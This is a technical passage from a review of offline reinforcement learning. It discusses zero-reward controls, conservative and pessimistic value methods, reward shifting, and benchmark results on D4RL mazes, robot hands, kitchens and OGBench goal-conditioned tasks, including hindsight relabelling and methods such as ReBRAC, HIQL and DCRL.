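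The seven-square maze shows the effect. Let γ be 0.9 and set every reward to 0. Suppose the learner assigns −10 to untried actions and to places where the recording breaks off, which is the worst total possible if no move costs more than 1. Treat the exit as a place where the robot can stay for good, worth 0. In square 3, the actions then have these values:

- East leads to the exit and is worth 0.
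- North leads into the dead end, where the recording breaks off, and is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9.
- South is untried and is worth −10.

The robot goes east and reaches the exit every time, although 80% of the recorded moves from square 3 go north and no reward marks the exit. Negating the true reward doesn't change this, because east is then worth −0.9, which is far better than −9.

Now suppose the recordings continue after the robot enters the dead end and show it standing there indefinitely. Staying in the dead end is then as safe as staying at the exit, and north is also worth 0. With the true reward, east is better. With zero rewards the two actions tie, and with negated rewards the robot chooses the dead end.

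The data must therefore ensure that any policy that stays within it is nearly as good as the best policy. Li and colleagues prove that, when runs have a time limit, it is enough for every recorded run that reaches the limit to earn nearly the best possible return. Runs that stop early can be arbitrarily bad. The data must also cover the best policy, and the method must be pessimistic enough that no false reward could make leaving the data worthwhile. Data from an optimal policy meets the first requirement because staying within it means acting optimally.

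The robot scores fit this account. The hopper's run ends when it falls, so longer runs usually have higher returns. ATAC trained on zero rewards kept the hopper upright for an average of 999.7 out of 1,000 steps, while runs in the medium dataset averaged 457. The running robot's runs all last 1,000 steps, however well it runs, and ATAC's advantage over cloning disappeared on that robot.

The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several other pessimistic methods, but not CQL or IQL. In the tabular setting, CQL's divergence penalty is zero only for a policy that copies the data, so CQL trained on zero rewards should copy the behaviour in the data. That matches its scores on the medium running data. Pessimism can't explain every result, because the Decision Transformer scored 60.7 on the hopping replay data with zero rewards, compared with 26.7 for ordinary cloning. Its use of the previous 20 steps may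 have helped.

In Meta-World, the relabelled data still contained information about success. Li and colleagues ended a run when it reached the goal and marked its last state as terminal, whereas failed runs timed out after 500 steps. A success therefore counts as an unlimited stay. They point out that the original environment, where every run lasts 500 steps, generally doesn't meet the condition. A terminal flag that appears only on success is close to a sparse reward, so the Meta-World results don't show that ATAC can find a goal that isn't marked in the data.

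### Zero-reward controls

A high score on a sparse-reward task doesn't show that the method used the reward. One can check by retraining with the reward set to zero and comparing the scores. A 0/1 reward is nonzero only on the few transitions that reach the goal, so the comparison measures what those labels contributed.

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) included an early version of this check, which Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) reported in full in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They wanted datasets for testing learned reward functions, and used advantage-weighted regression, which trains its policy by weighted cloning. On the medium running data, the return was 4,096 with the true reward and 3,898 with every reward set to zero. In a maze whose data showed a ball moving between random targets, the return fell from 134.6 to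 34.5. The maze's true reward depended on the distance to the goal, so this didn't test sparse rewards, but it does show that some navigation data requires a reward.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the three false rewards to screen new datasets. Their Meta-World data came from agents that were still learning, with recording stopped at roughly 50% success. IQL gave very different results on this data and on the scripted runs that Li and colleagues had recorded:

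| Task and data | True reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close a box, scripted runs | 58% | 54% |
| Close a box, learning agents | 93% | 0.5% |
| Open a drawer, scripted runs | 93% | 84% |
| Open a drawer, learning agents | 100% | 26% |

When all rewards are zero, the correct values in IQL are all 0, so every recorded action gets the same weight and IQL becomes plain behaviour cloning. Cloning works well on data from scripted runs and badly on data from a beginner's mistakes. Readers therefore can't tell from the benchmark's name whether a result depended on the reward.

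For IQL, a cloning baseline is almost the same test as a zero-reward control. This isn't true of ATAC, which scored 94.0 on the medium hopping data with zero rewards, while cloning scored 53.3. Someone who compared only ATAC's true-reward score with cloning's score would attribute a gain of more than 30 points to the reward, even though ATAC makes that gain without it.

A fair control uses the same transitions, terminal flags and tuning procedure in both runs. CQL's collapse without the falls shows why the data must match. If only successes have a terminal flag, another run without those flags would show how much the agent learns from them.

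The choice of constant reward can also change the result. On random hopping data, Shin and colleagues obtained a return of 29 when every reward was set to zero, 130 when every reward was set to the dataset's average, and 123 with the true rewards. A likely reason is that a constant positive reward gives the hopper credit for every step before it falls. These returns are averages over only three training runs.

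Some later work on learned rewards uses zero-reward scores as a reference point. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a zero-reward score next to the true-reward score for every task, and treats the two as lower and upper bounds for most tasks.

### Robustness or insensitivity

Li and colleagues present their finding mainly as a strength. A method that succeeds if either the reward or the data is right could be useful where nobody can write down a good reward, and could also make training safer. They removed every unsafe transition from 16 datasets of simulated point robots and cars, then trained ATAC as usual. It stayed within the safety limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each task. On four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC's safety cost was about three to six times the limit.

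The same property makes a policy hard to redirect. If there is only one way to stay within the data, changing the reward won't change the behaviour much. Li and colleagues warn that offline methods may reproduce social biases in the data even after someone corrects the reward labels. They also expect more varied data to make a method more sensitive to its reward. Greater sensitivity helps if the reward is right, but it also makes a wrong reward more harmful.

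If the data for a sparse-reward task contains well-supported ways to fail, as in the maze where the robot can stand in the dead end, pessimism alone can't identify the goal. A correct reward of 1 still can, as long as the penalty for rare actions isn't large enough to cancel it.

### Adding a constant to every reward

If runs never end, adding a constant b to every reward raises every policy's discounted total by b/(1−γ), so the best policy stays the same. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that the shift can still change learning a great deal. A positive shift acts like extra pessimism and a negative shift acts like optimism, because a new network's Q-values start near zero. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises the correct values by 100, so an untried action whose value stays near zero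 is rated about 100 too low. Subtracting 1 makes the rating about 100 too high.

This is why the two common ways of coding a goal as a reward give different results. An initial value of 0 is at the bottom of the range of correct values when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for every other move, but at the top when the reward is 0 for success and −1 for every other move, because correct values then range from −100 to 0.

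Sun and colleagues added positive and negative constants to the rewards of BCQ and CQL on offline robot datasets. The positive shift improved performance in every experiment and the negative shift reduced it. They acknowledge that there is no theory for choosing the size of the constant. The effect is less reliable than an explicit penalty, because a network can raise the values of all actions together as it trains, including untried ones. The constant doesn't change CQL's own penalty, which depends only on differences between action values.

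When a run ends at the goal, the −1/0 coding does more than shift the values. For a state with n moves before the successful one, the two codings give

- 0/1 coding: γⁿ
- −1/0 coding: −(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = (γⁿ − 1)/(1−γ)

The second is the first minus 1, all divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, this makes every difference in value between routes to the goal 100 times larger. A hundred moves from the exit, the action gap grows from 0.004 to 0.37. The limit on CQL's α rises by the same factor, as it does with any rescaling of the rewards, and reaches about 0.7 on the fifty-step route, provided a failed run keeps losing 1 per move. TD3+BC is much less affected because it normalises its Q-values. In the earlier example with states up to 200 steps from the goal, the typical benefit of avoiding a wasted step changes only from 0.025 to 0.019.

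The condition about failed runs is essential. Under the −1/0 coding, completing the fifty-step route gives a return of −39.5. If a wrong move ended the run immediately, failing would give a return of only −1, and the best policy would be to fail as soon as possible. The 0/1 coding doesn't have this problem because a failed run gets zero reward no matter when it ends.

Researchers encode the reward in several ways for D4RL's ant mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot receives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) says that earlier methods typically subtract a constant such as 1. It instead multiplies the reward by 1,000, which it says may explain its weaker results in the largest mazes. *RORL* (2022) replaces 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 10, citing the work on reward shifting, whereas others had used −2 and 2. The choice may matter less for methods without a critic,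 such as the sequence model *Reinformer* (2024). Adding 1 to its reward, already multiplied by 100, changed three maze scores by less than their reported spread, but on a fourth dataset training failed numerically without the added 1.

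## Benchmarks with one goal: mazes, kitchens and robot hands

Most comparisons of offline methods use D4RL, which also includes the running and hopping robots from earlier sections. Unlike those robot tasks, D4RL's mazes and kitchen have sparse rewards, and its robot hand must learn from a few human demonstrations. In the larger mazes, policies cloned from the data never reach the goal, while policies trained with the best offline methods reach it more than half the time.

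### The tasks and their scores

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a goal. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and the only reward is 1 for arriving. The policy controls the robot's joints, so it has to coordinate the legs as well as find the route. The three maze layouts are U-shaped, medium and large. The robot walked between hand-picked places in the "play" datasets and between random ones in the "diverse" datasets. A learner has to stitch parts of these runs into a route to the goal.

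In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm has to put several objects, such as a microwave and a kettle, into their target positions within one episode. It receives a reward of 1 for each object that gets there and 0 otherwise. The data comes from people operating the arm by remote control.

In the Adroit tasks, a robot hand with 24 joints has to turn a pen, hammer in a nail, open a door or move a ball. The "human" datasets contain a few demonstrations, the "cloned" datasets add runs by a policy cloned from them, and the "expert" datasets come from a fully trained policy.

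The exact formula for a D4RL score is:

score = 100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list the reference returns:

| Task | Random policy | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 0 | 1 |
| Pen | 96.26 | 3,076.83 |
| Door | −56.51 | 2,880.57 |
| Hammer | −274.86 | 12,794.13 |
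| Moving a ball | −6.43 | 4,233.88 |

An AntMaze score is the percentage of test runs that reach the goal. A kitchen score is harder to interpret. The robot earns a separate reward for each object, so it could score 50 without ever completing the whole task.

The reference returns also suggest that the hand tasks' rewards are not strictly sparse. A random policy's return for hammering is −274.86, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise could not produce a negative return. The hand tasks are therefore better evidence about scarce data than about sparse rewards.

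### Conservative Q-learning in 2020

When Kumar and colleagues introduced CQL, they obtained these maze scores:

| Maze and data | Cloning | BEAR | CQL(H) | CQL(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 65.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 55.0 | 61.0 | 84.0 | 61.0 |
| Medium, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 4.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 8.0 | 53.7 | 5.1 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 3.2 |
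| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 2.3 |

Only CQL(H) made real progress in the medium and large mazes. Cloning fails there because of the data rather than the mazes' difficulty, since clones trained on expert data reached the goal of a medium maze in more than half of their attempts.

The gap between the two versions of CQL is harder to explain, because CQL(ρ) fails in these mazes even though both versions penalise unsupported actions. One possible reason is that CQL(ρ) samples only from the previous policy, so if the policy rarely takes an overestimated action, CQL(ρ) may not penalise that action until the policy has already shifted towards it.

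The strength of the penalty mattered just as much. In the large mazes, CQL(H) with automatic tuning of α succeeded in 15% of runs on the play data and 14% on the diverse data. With α fixed at 5, it succeeded in 2% and 5%. Kumar and colleagues also report better results than their published scores in the mazes and the kitchen with a different backup, which draws ten actions from the policy in the next state and uses the highest of their Q-values.

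CQL's lead in the kitchen was smaller:

| Kitchen data | Cloning | CQL(H) | CQL(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 33.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Partial | 33.8 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| Undirected | 47.5 | 51.0 | 52.4 |

CQL(H) scored above 40 on all three datasets. Behaviour cloning also scored above 40 on the undirected data, where the 3.5-point difference between the two methods is based on only four training runs.

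On the human demonstrations for the robot hand, CQL(H) scored 9.9 for opening a door, against 0.5 for behaviour cloning, and 37.5 for turning a pen, against 34.4. On the cloned pen data it did much worse than behaviour cloning, scoring 39.2 against 56.9. It scored 0.2 for moving a ball, a return of about 2 compared with the expert's 4,234.

Results that Tarasov and colleagues collected for the ball task show why it defeats every method:

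| Method | Human data | Cloned data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.0 | −0.1 | 101.3 |
| CQL | 0.2 | −0.1 | 95.0 |
| IQL | 0.1 | 0.2 | 106.5 |
| ReBRAC | 0.0 | 0.9 | 106.6 |

The task and the reward are the same in all three columns, and every method succeeds with expert data, so neither the conservative penalty nor the horizon can be the main obstacle. The human and cloned data contain too little to learn from. A few demonstrations can sometimes be enough, though. On the human pen data, ReBRAC scored 103.5, three times as much as behaviour cloning.

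### The mazes after 2020

Later methods improved the maze scores considerably, but not all of them did. The table combines scores from the methods' original papers, as Kim and Oh list them, with the results that Tarasov and colleagues obtained after tuning each method themselves:

| Maze and data | TD3+BC, original | TD3+BC, retuned | IQL, original | IQL, retuned | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
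| U-shaped | 78.6 | 66.3 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 97.8 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 71.4 | 53.8 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 88.3 |
| Medium, play | 10.6 | 26.5 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 84.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 3.0 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 61.7 | 76.3 |
| Large, play | 0.2 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 60.4 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 27.6 | 54.4 |
| Average | 27.3 | 28.7 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 76.8 |

TD3+BC almost never reaches the goal of a large maze, and too much cloning cannot be the only cause. At the default cloning weight, the policy will deviate very little from the data to avoid a wasted step, but Tarasov and colleagues also tried much weaker cloning. Relative to normalised Q-values, the default weight is 0.4, and their other settings for the mazes ran from 0.0005 to 0.003. Averaged over all the settings, the score was 0.0 on one large-maze dataset and 0.2 on the other.

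IQL did far better. Without a reward it reduces to plain behaviour cloning, which scores 0 in the medium and large mazes, so its success there must come from the reward.

ReBRAC did better still, although it builds directly on TD3+BC. Its cloning weights in the mazes were 0.001 to 0.003, at least 130 times weaker than TD3+BC's default. Yet when Tarasov and colleagues removed the actor's cloning term, the average maze score fell from 75.3 to 0.1.

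### Raising the discount factor

Tarasov and colleagues raised the discount factor in the mazes from the usual 0.99 to 0.999 because the episodes are long. After 1,000 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves 0.00004 of the reward, while 0.999 leaves 0.37. They also multiplied the reward by 100, but with a discount factor of 0.99 that would still leave only 0.004 of the original reward.

The change has a cost. Wasting one step lowers a state's value by 1% at 0.99, but by only 0.1% at 0.999. The action gap, relative to the value itself, is thus ten times smaller everywhere. Its absolute size depends on the distance from the goal. With a reward of 1, a wasted step costs:

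| Steps from the goal | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 |
| 250 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 500 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.0004 |

The higher discount factor makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart within about 250 steps of the goal, but easier to tell apart further away. At 1,000 steps, the gap between their values is almost a thousand times larger than with the lower discount factor. A higher discount factor therefore suits a maze where the robot starts far from the goal and a few wasted steps near the end are acceptable.

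The smaller relative gap also makes a discount factor as high as 0.999 hard to combine with strong cloning. In a state with an average Q-value, the cloning penalty at TD3+BC's default weight cancels the benefit of avoiding a wasted step once the action differs from the recorded one by 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. With ReBRAC's weight of 0.002, the difference can reach 0.71 before this happens.

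Another risk is that one-step errors can now build up over roughly 1,000 steps instead of 100. The experiments in which Tarasov and colleagues changed one component at a time suggest that the critic has to be stable enough for this:

| Version | Average maze score |
|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 75.3 |
| ReBRAC with a discount factor of 0.99 | 21.0 |
| ReBRAC without layer normalisation | 0.0 |
| ReBRAC with one hidden layer fewer | 18.1 |
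| ReBRAC without the critic's penalty | 72.2 |
| TD3+BC | 18.5 |
| TD3+BC with a discount factor of 0.999 | 17.5 |
| TD3+BC with layer normalisation | 35.6 |
| TD3+BC with one hidden layer more | 44.1 |

Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network and helps stop Q-values from growing far too large on unfamiliar actions. ReBRAC never reached a goal without layer normalisation. The higher discount factor was also essential to ReBRAC but did not help TD3+BC, so a longer horizon helps only if the critic can use it.

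The critic's penalty, the part of ReBRAC that most resembles CQL, contributed only 3 points. Most of the improvement over TD3+BC came from changes unrelated to how the method treats unsupported actions. This suggests that TD3+BC fails in the mazes largely because it doesn't learn the values of distant states. The experiments used only four training runs per dataset, but differences of more than 50 points are too large to be noise.

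Network depth also affected scores, which in some mazes rose with up to five hidden layers and then levelled off or fell with six. On most of the datasets, shrinking the critic lowered scores the most.

### Passing reward back over several steps

Kim and Oh kept CQL's penalty and changed its backup. Their method, conservative Peng's Q(λ), replaces the one-step target with one that also uses what happened later in the recorded run. It works backwards through five recorded steps and computes a target for each:

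target now = r + γ · [(1 − λ) · Q(s′, policy's action) + λ · target at the next step]

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary one-step backup. As λ approaches 1, the target depends more on the recorded rewards and less on the critic's estimates. Reward from the goal also propagates to earlier steps faster, as it does with DQfD's ten-step targets.

The drawback is a bias towards the recorded behaviour. With complete trajectories, the values converge to those of a mixed policy, which follows the behaviour policy a fraction λ of the time and the learned policy otherwise. This mixing reduces the influence of unsupported actions, so a weaker penalty may be enough to control them. But it also lowers the value of routes that the behaviour policy seldom completes.

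The earlier 50-step route shows how large this bias can be. It had ten states in which only 10% of the recorded actions were right. Even if the learned policy always chooses correctly, at λ = 0.1 the mixed policy chooses correctly with probability 0.91 in each of these states, so all ten choices are correct 39% of the time. At λ = 0.5 that figure falls to 0.25%, which removes almost all of the goal's value from the starting state. Kim and Oh accept that one-step backups can be better when the data is poor.

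Their clearest evidence that the method reduces pessimism comes from a walking robot with dense rewards. They trained on 200,000 steps from a policy with a score of 20 and kept α at 5:

| Method | Score | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 45.9 | 75.9 |
| Peng's Q(λ) with CQL's penalty, λ = 0.3 | 63.5 | 129.6 |
| Peng's Q(λ) with CQL's penalty, λ = 0.7 | 81.3 | 174.3 |
| Peng's Q(λ) without a penalty, λ = 0.7 | 0.1 | 438.7 |

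The average Q-value of the behaviour policy was about 193, so CQL's values were far too low. Using several recorded steps corrected much of this, but the penalty was still needed. On the standard walking datasets, CQL's score was much more sensitive to α than the new method's. On five of the 15 locomotion datasets, Kim and Oh got their best results with an α of 0.1, whereas CQL usually uses 5 or 10.

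The maze results look like a similar success:

| Maze and data | CQL, 2020 | Peng's Q(λ) with CQL's penalty | Chosen α | Chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 74.0 | 96.7 | 7 | 0.1 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 84.0 | 68.6 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 72.4 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 71.7 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 41.6 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 46.6 | 5 | 0.0 |

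The last two columns are evidence against that reading. The chosen α was never below 5, so the advantage of a weaker penalty did not carry over from the locomotion tasks. In the medium and large mazes λ was small. On the diverse data from the large maze it was zero, so the score there tripled without any multi-step backup.

Something else must have produced that gain. Kim and Oh gave the critic five hidden layers in the mazes, compared with three in the original CQL, and used different settings for the automatic tuning. The extra depth is a plausible explanation, since depth also greatly affected ReBRAC's performance. CQL's 2020 score of 14.9 is therefore weak evidence of how well one-step conservative learning can do in a large maze.

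Other attempts to soften the penalty have not reliably helped in the mazes either. MCQ, a "mildly conservative" version of Q-learning, clearly beats CQL on the locomotion tasks, with a total score of 1,188 against 1,010. In the large mazes, Kim and Oh quote scores of only 2.5 and 7.5 for MCQ. These maze scores come from another group's reproduction, so poor tuning may partly explain them.

### How far to trust the scores

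A published score usually depends on having tested many settings in the environment, which is exactly what offline learning is supposed to avoid. Tarasov and colleagues estimated how much this helps. For each method, they calculated the best maze score a user could expect after testing a given number of randomly chosen settings:

| Settings tested | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 29.8 | 67.9 |
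| 2 | 10.7 | 38.0 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 48.7 | 78.3 |
| 10 | — | 53.2 | 79.9 |

With a single attempt at choosing settings, IQL would be expected to score about half its published average. ReBRAC loses much less, although its range of settings was already narrow and its discount factor already suited the mazes. Tarasov and colleagues chose settings on four training runs and reported results from ten new ones, to guard against scores inflated by lucky runs during selection. For conservative Peng's Q(λ), Kim and Oh chose the best of up to 56 combinations of α and λ for each dataset.

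Scores also come from different versions of the data. Tarasov and colleagues used the second revision of the maze datasets and warn that the original version had numerous faults, but the CQL scores in their comparison date from 2020 and are based on the original data. Kim and Oh also tested their method on the original version, so their average of 66.3 is not directly comparable with ReBRAC's 76.8. Their tables leave ReBRAC out.

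The same method can get quite different results within one paper. In the main maze comparison by Tarasov and colleagues, TD3+BC averages 28.7 across six datasets. In their online fine-tuning experiments, it averages 46.4 on the same datasets at the end of offline training. This includes a score of 21.5 on a large-maze dataset where it scored 0 in the main comparison.

Scores also vary widely between training runs. On the play data from the large maze, ReBRAC's average score of 60.4 has a standard deviation of 26.1 over ten runs, so the average is uncertain by about 8 points. Its 18-point lead over IQL is probably real, but a lead of that size would be weak evidence with the four or five runs that many papers use.

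By 2023, scores on D4RL's locomotion tasks had stopped improving, so Tarasov and colleagues added a benchmark based on camera images. There was still plenty of room for improvement in the large mazes and on the human and cloned data for moving a ball. Locomotion scores are also a poor guide to performance in the mazes. SAC-N and EDAC, which train many critics to guard against overestimation, average 84.4 and 85.2 on the locomotion tasks, more than ReBRAC's 81.2, but both score 0 in the medium and large mazes. MSG, which gives each critic its own training targets, averages 80.5 across the mazes but needs 64 critics.

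## Benchmarks in which any state can be the goal

Each D4RL maze tests a single route from one start to one goal. Goal-conditioned benchmarks are more demanding because one policy must learn to reach many goals from the same dataset. The dataset doesn't need recorded rewards, because the data already show which states each run reached.

### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight relabelling treats a state that a run reached later as if it had been the goal from the start. In the seven-square maze, eighty runs go from square 1 through squares 2 and 3 into the dead end D. As attempts to reach the exit, they are failures. After relabelling, each one contains six successes:

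| From | Goal | Recorded move | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | Square 2 | East | 1 |
| Square 1 | Square 3 | East | 0.9 |
| Square 1 | D | East | 0.81 |
| Square 2 | Square 3 | East | 1 |
| Square 2 | D | East | 0.9 |
| Square 3 | D | North | 1 |

A run of T moves gives T(T + 1)/2 successes, or about half a million for a run of 1,000 moves.

Relabelling helps even without value estimates. Goal-conditioned cloning predicts the recorded action from the current state and a later state of the same run. An ordinary clone goes north from square 3 in 80% of attempts. With the exit as the goal, the only examples in square 3 come from the twenty runs that reached the exit, so the goal-conditioned clone always goes east. It has no example of heading for the exit from square 1, because no run covers the whole route. Q-learning can learn that route by stitching runs together if it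 also labels runs with goals from other runs.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) reports that goal-conditioned cloning succeeded 41% and 39% of the time on D4RL's two large-maze datasets. Plain cloning scored 0 there in the 2020 comparison, which used an older version of the data. IQL originally scored 47.5 and 39.6, so knowing the goal can explain much of the apparent benefit of learning values.

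### Missing failures, and how to supply them

If every goal is a state reached later in the same run, the relabelled data contains no failures. Twenty runs go east from square 3, so east is well supported there. But none of those runs ends in D, so the data has no example of going east from square 3 with D as the goal. As with the untried move south, nothing in the data corrects an initial guess that is too high, so a robot sent to D may go east instead of north.

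Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Models*, create artificial failures by drawing a different action for each recorded state and goal, with probability proportional to exp(Q), and training its value towards 0. This assumes that any action other than the recorded one misses the goal, unless another run shows otherwise. A slightly different grasp often works as well, so they discard sampled actions that are too close to the recorded one.

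Chebotar and colleagues point out that CQL(H) pushes down the values of the same distribution of actions. CQL keeps pushing however low a value gets, unless the squared error opposes it, whereas the push towards 0 stops at 0. With a single reward of 1, no correct value can be below 0. Rare actions are still undervalued. In a table, if an action appears p times as a recorded success and q times as an artificial failure, its value settles at p/(p + q) of its target. One success for every nine artificial failures therefore leaves it at a tenth of its target.

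Actionable Models also joins separate runs, using a method Chebotar and colleagues call goal chaining. They label part of a run with a random goal from the dataset. If that part doesn't end at the goal, its last step receives the current Q-value for reaching the goal from there instead of a fixed reward. What the model learned from another run can then inform the value estimates for this one.

Actionable Models trained one policy in simulation for four robot-arm tasks, using camera images and the recorded training runs of four expert policies. Its method beat goal-conditioned cloning on every task. Q-learning with relabelling alone learned none of them. Adding random goals as failures let it learn only the simplest task, and it still did worse than cloning there. A random goal may come from a different scene, so it gives the critic little information about which action is better in the current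 one.

The real-robot dataset held over 800,000 episodes, none of them produced by a goal-conditioned policy. Q-learning with relabelling alone had a success rate of 0%. The full method placed an object in a container in 66% of attempts, but in only 8% without goal chaining. The versions with and without artificial failures used the same Q-learning system, so comparing them gives good evidence that goal-conditioned Q-learning can need pessimism about untried actions. The comparison only tests whether pessimism is present or absent, so it does not show how strong the pessimism should be.

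### OGBench

OGBench has 85 datasets. In its mazes, a policy controls a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid with 21 joints. The longest route takes about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 in D4RL's mazes. Other tasks include moving a football, rearranging cubes with a robot arm, and drawing. In the puzzle tasks, the arm must make a grid of buttons match a target colour pattern, and pressing a button switches its own colour and those of its neighbours.

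Park and colleagues generated several kinds of data:

- "Navigate" data shows a noisy expert walking between random places in a maze.
- "Stitch" data contains only short walks of at most four maze cells, and a test route may require joining up to eight of them.
- "Explore" data comes from walking in random directions with heavy noise. It covers the maze well but contains almost no purposeful behaviour.
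- "Play" data shows a scripted arm handling random objects or pressing random buttons. A "noisy" version adds larger, independent errors and so covers more states.

The score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal, averaged over five pairs of starts and goals. Testing only one pair can be misleading. IQL succeeded in 64% of attempts at D4RL's single goal in the large maze when trained on the diverse data, and a quasimetric method succeeded in 37%. In the same maze with OGBench's five goals and data, IQL succeeded in 34% and the quasimetric method in 75%.

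Park and colleagues tested six methods. Besides goal-conditioned cloning, they ran IQL and a variant, IVL, that learns only state values. Quasimetric learning estimates the number of steps between two states and builds the triangle inequality into the network, so a direct route can never appear longer than a detour. Contrastive learning trains a classifier to distinguish states that followed an action from random states. This gives the value of the behaviour policy, which the method then improves once. The hierarchical method, HIQL, learns values as IVL does but trains two policies: one picks a subgoal several steps ahead and the other picks actions to reach it. These are some of the success rates in percent:

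| Task and data | Cloning | IVL | IQL | Quasimetric | Contrastive | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze, navigate | 29 | 72 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Ant, large maze, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
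| One cube, play | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Three cubes, play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Four cubes, play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3×3 puzzle, play | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 4×6 puzzle, play | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Conservative Q-learning was not one of the six methods, so the zeros in this table are not evidence that it fails on these tasks. IQL is not a substitute for it because IQL has no conservative penalty.

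On these tasks, IQL, quasimetric learning and contrastive learning all train the actor to maximise the critic's value plus a behaviour-cloning term. Their scores in the table range from 34% to 83% in the large ant maze, and on the 3×3 puzzle IQL scores 95% while the other two almost always fail. The critic evidently matters far more here than the presence of the cloning term.

HIQL and IVL learn their values in the same way, yet HIQL scores 65% in the giant ant maze and IVL scores 0%. IVL's policy has to distinguish good single steps from bad ones. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, one step of progress changes the value by only 0.05 at a distance of 300 steps from the goal. HIQL chooses a subgoal 25 steps ahead, where the difference is 1.4, and a small error in the values is much less likely to hide it. A learned value function can therefore be good enough to guide a robot across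 a maze even when the policy trained directly on it never reaches the goal.

Coverage also has a large effect. When Park and colleagues removed the noise from an expert's actions in the one-cube task, success fell from 99% to 6%. The noisy demonstrations were worse, but they covered many more states. Coverage alone isn't sufficient, since on the explore data for the large ant maze, the best method, IVL, succeeded only 10% of the time.

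### Two methods from 2026

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, change the order in which the critic learns. Their method, DCRL, cuts a recorded segment in half repeatedly until only single steps remain. It trains the values of the single steps first, then of longer and longer pieces. If every move has a predictable outcome, the value of a segment from s to g through its midpoint w is

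V(s, g) = V(s, w) · V(w, g)

A single step is worth γ, two steps γ², and four steps γ⁴. For a segment of 1,024 steps, the longest chain of dependent estimates has ten levels, compared with 1,023 for one-step backups. The formula contains no maximum, so it can't favour an overestimated alternative. But it only covers recorded routes, so a second loss uses backups over several steps, with goals from the whole dataset, to find shorter routes that join different runs.

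Jeon and Lee compared 14 methods on five long tasks, with 100 million to a billion recorded transitions per task. The scores are therefore not comparable with those in the previous table. SAC+BC combines one-step backups with a behaviour-cloning term, and SHARSA is the strongest earlier hierarchical method:

| Task | Cloning | SAC+BC | IQL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 5 | 3 | 42 | 93 |
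| 4×5 puzzle | 0 | 19 | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 0 | 11 | 17 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 39 | 41 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

The method depends on training short segments before long ones. When Jeon and Lee reversed the order, success in the giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. Overestimation from taking a maximum seems to have been a smaller problem. On ten standard tasks, restoring the maximum lowered average success from 68% to 62%, while removing the recursion lowered it to 39%.

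DCRL does worse than SHARSA on the cube tasks, although these take fewer steps than the humanoid maze. Jeon and Lee conclude that horizon length can't be the only difficulty in the cube tasks. The product formula generally fails when actions have random outcomes, because the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages.

Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, instead train a model to predict the state the current policy will reach in n steps, for any n. An ordinary model predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors compound. The universal horizon model (UHM) predicts the later state directly. They train it by bootstrapping, so that its prediction for n + 1 steps from one state matches its prediction for n steps from the next state. The critic uses the predicted state in its backup,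 with a cap on n because very distant predictions are unreliable.

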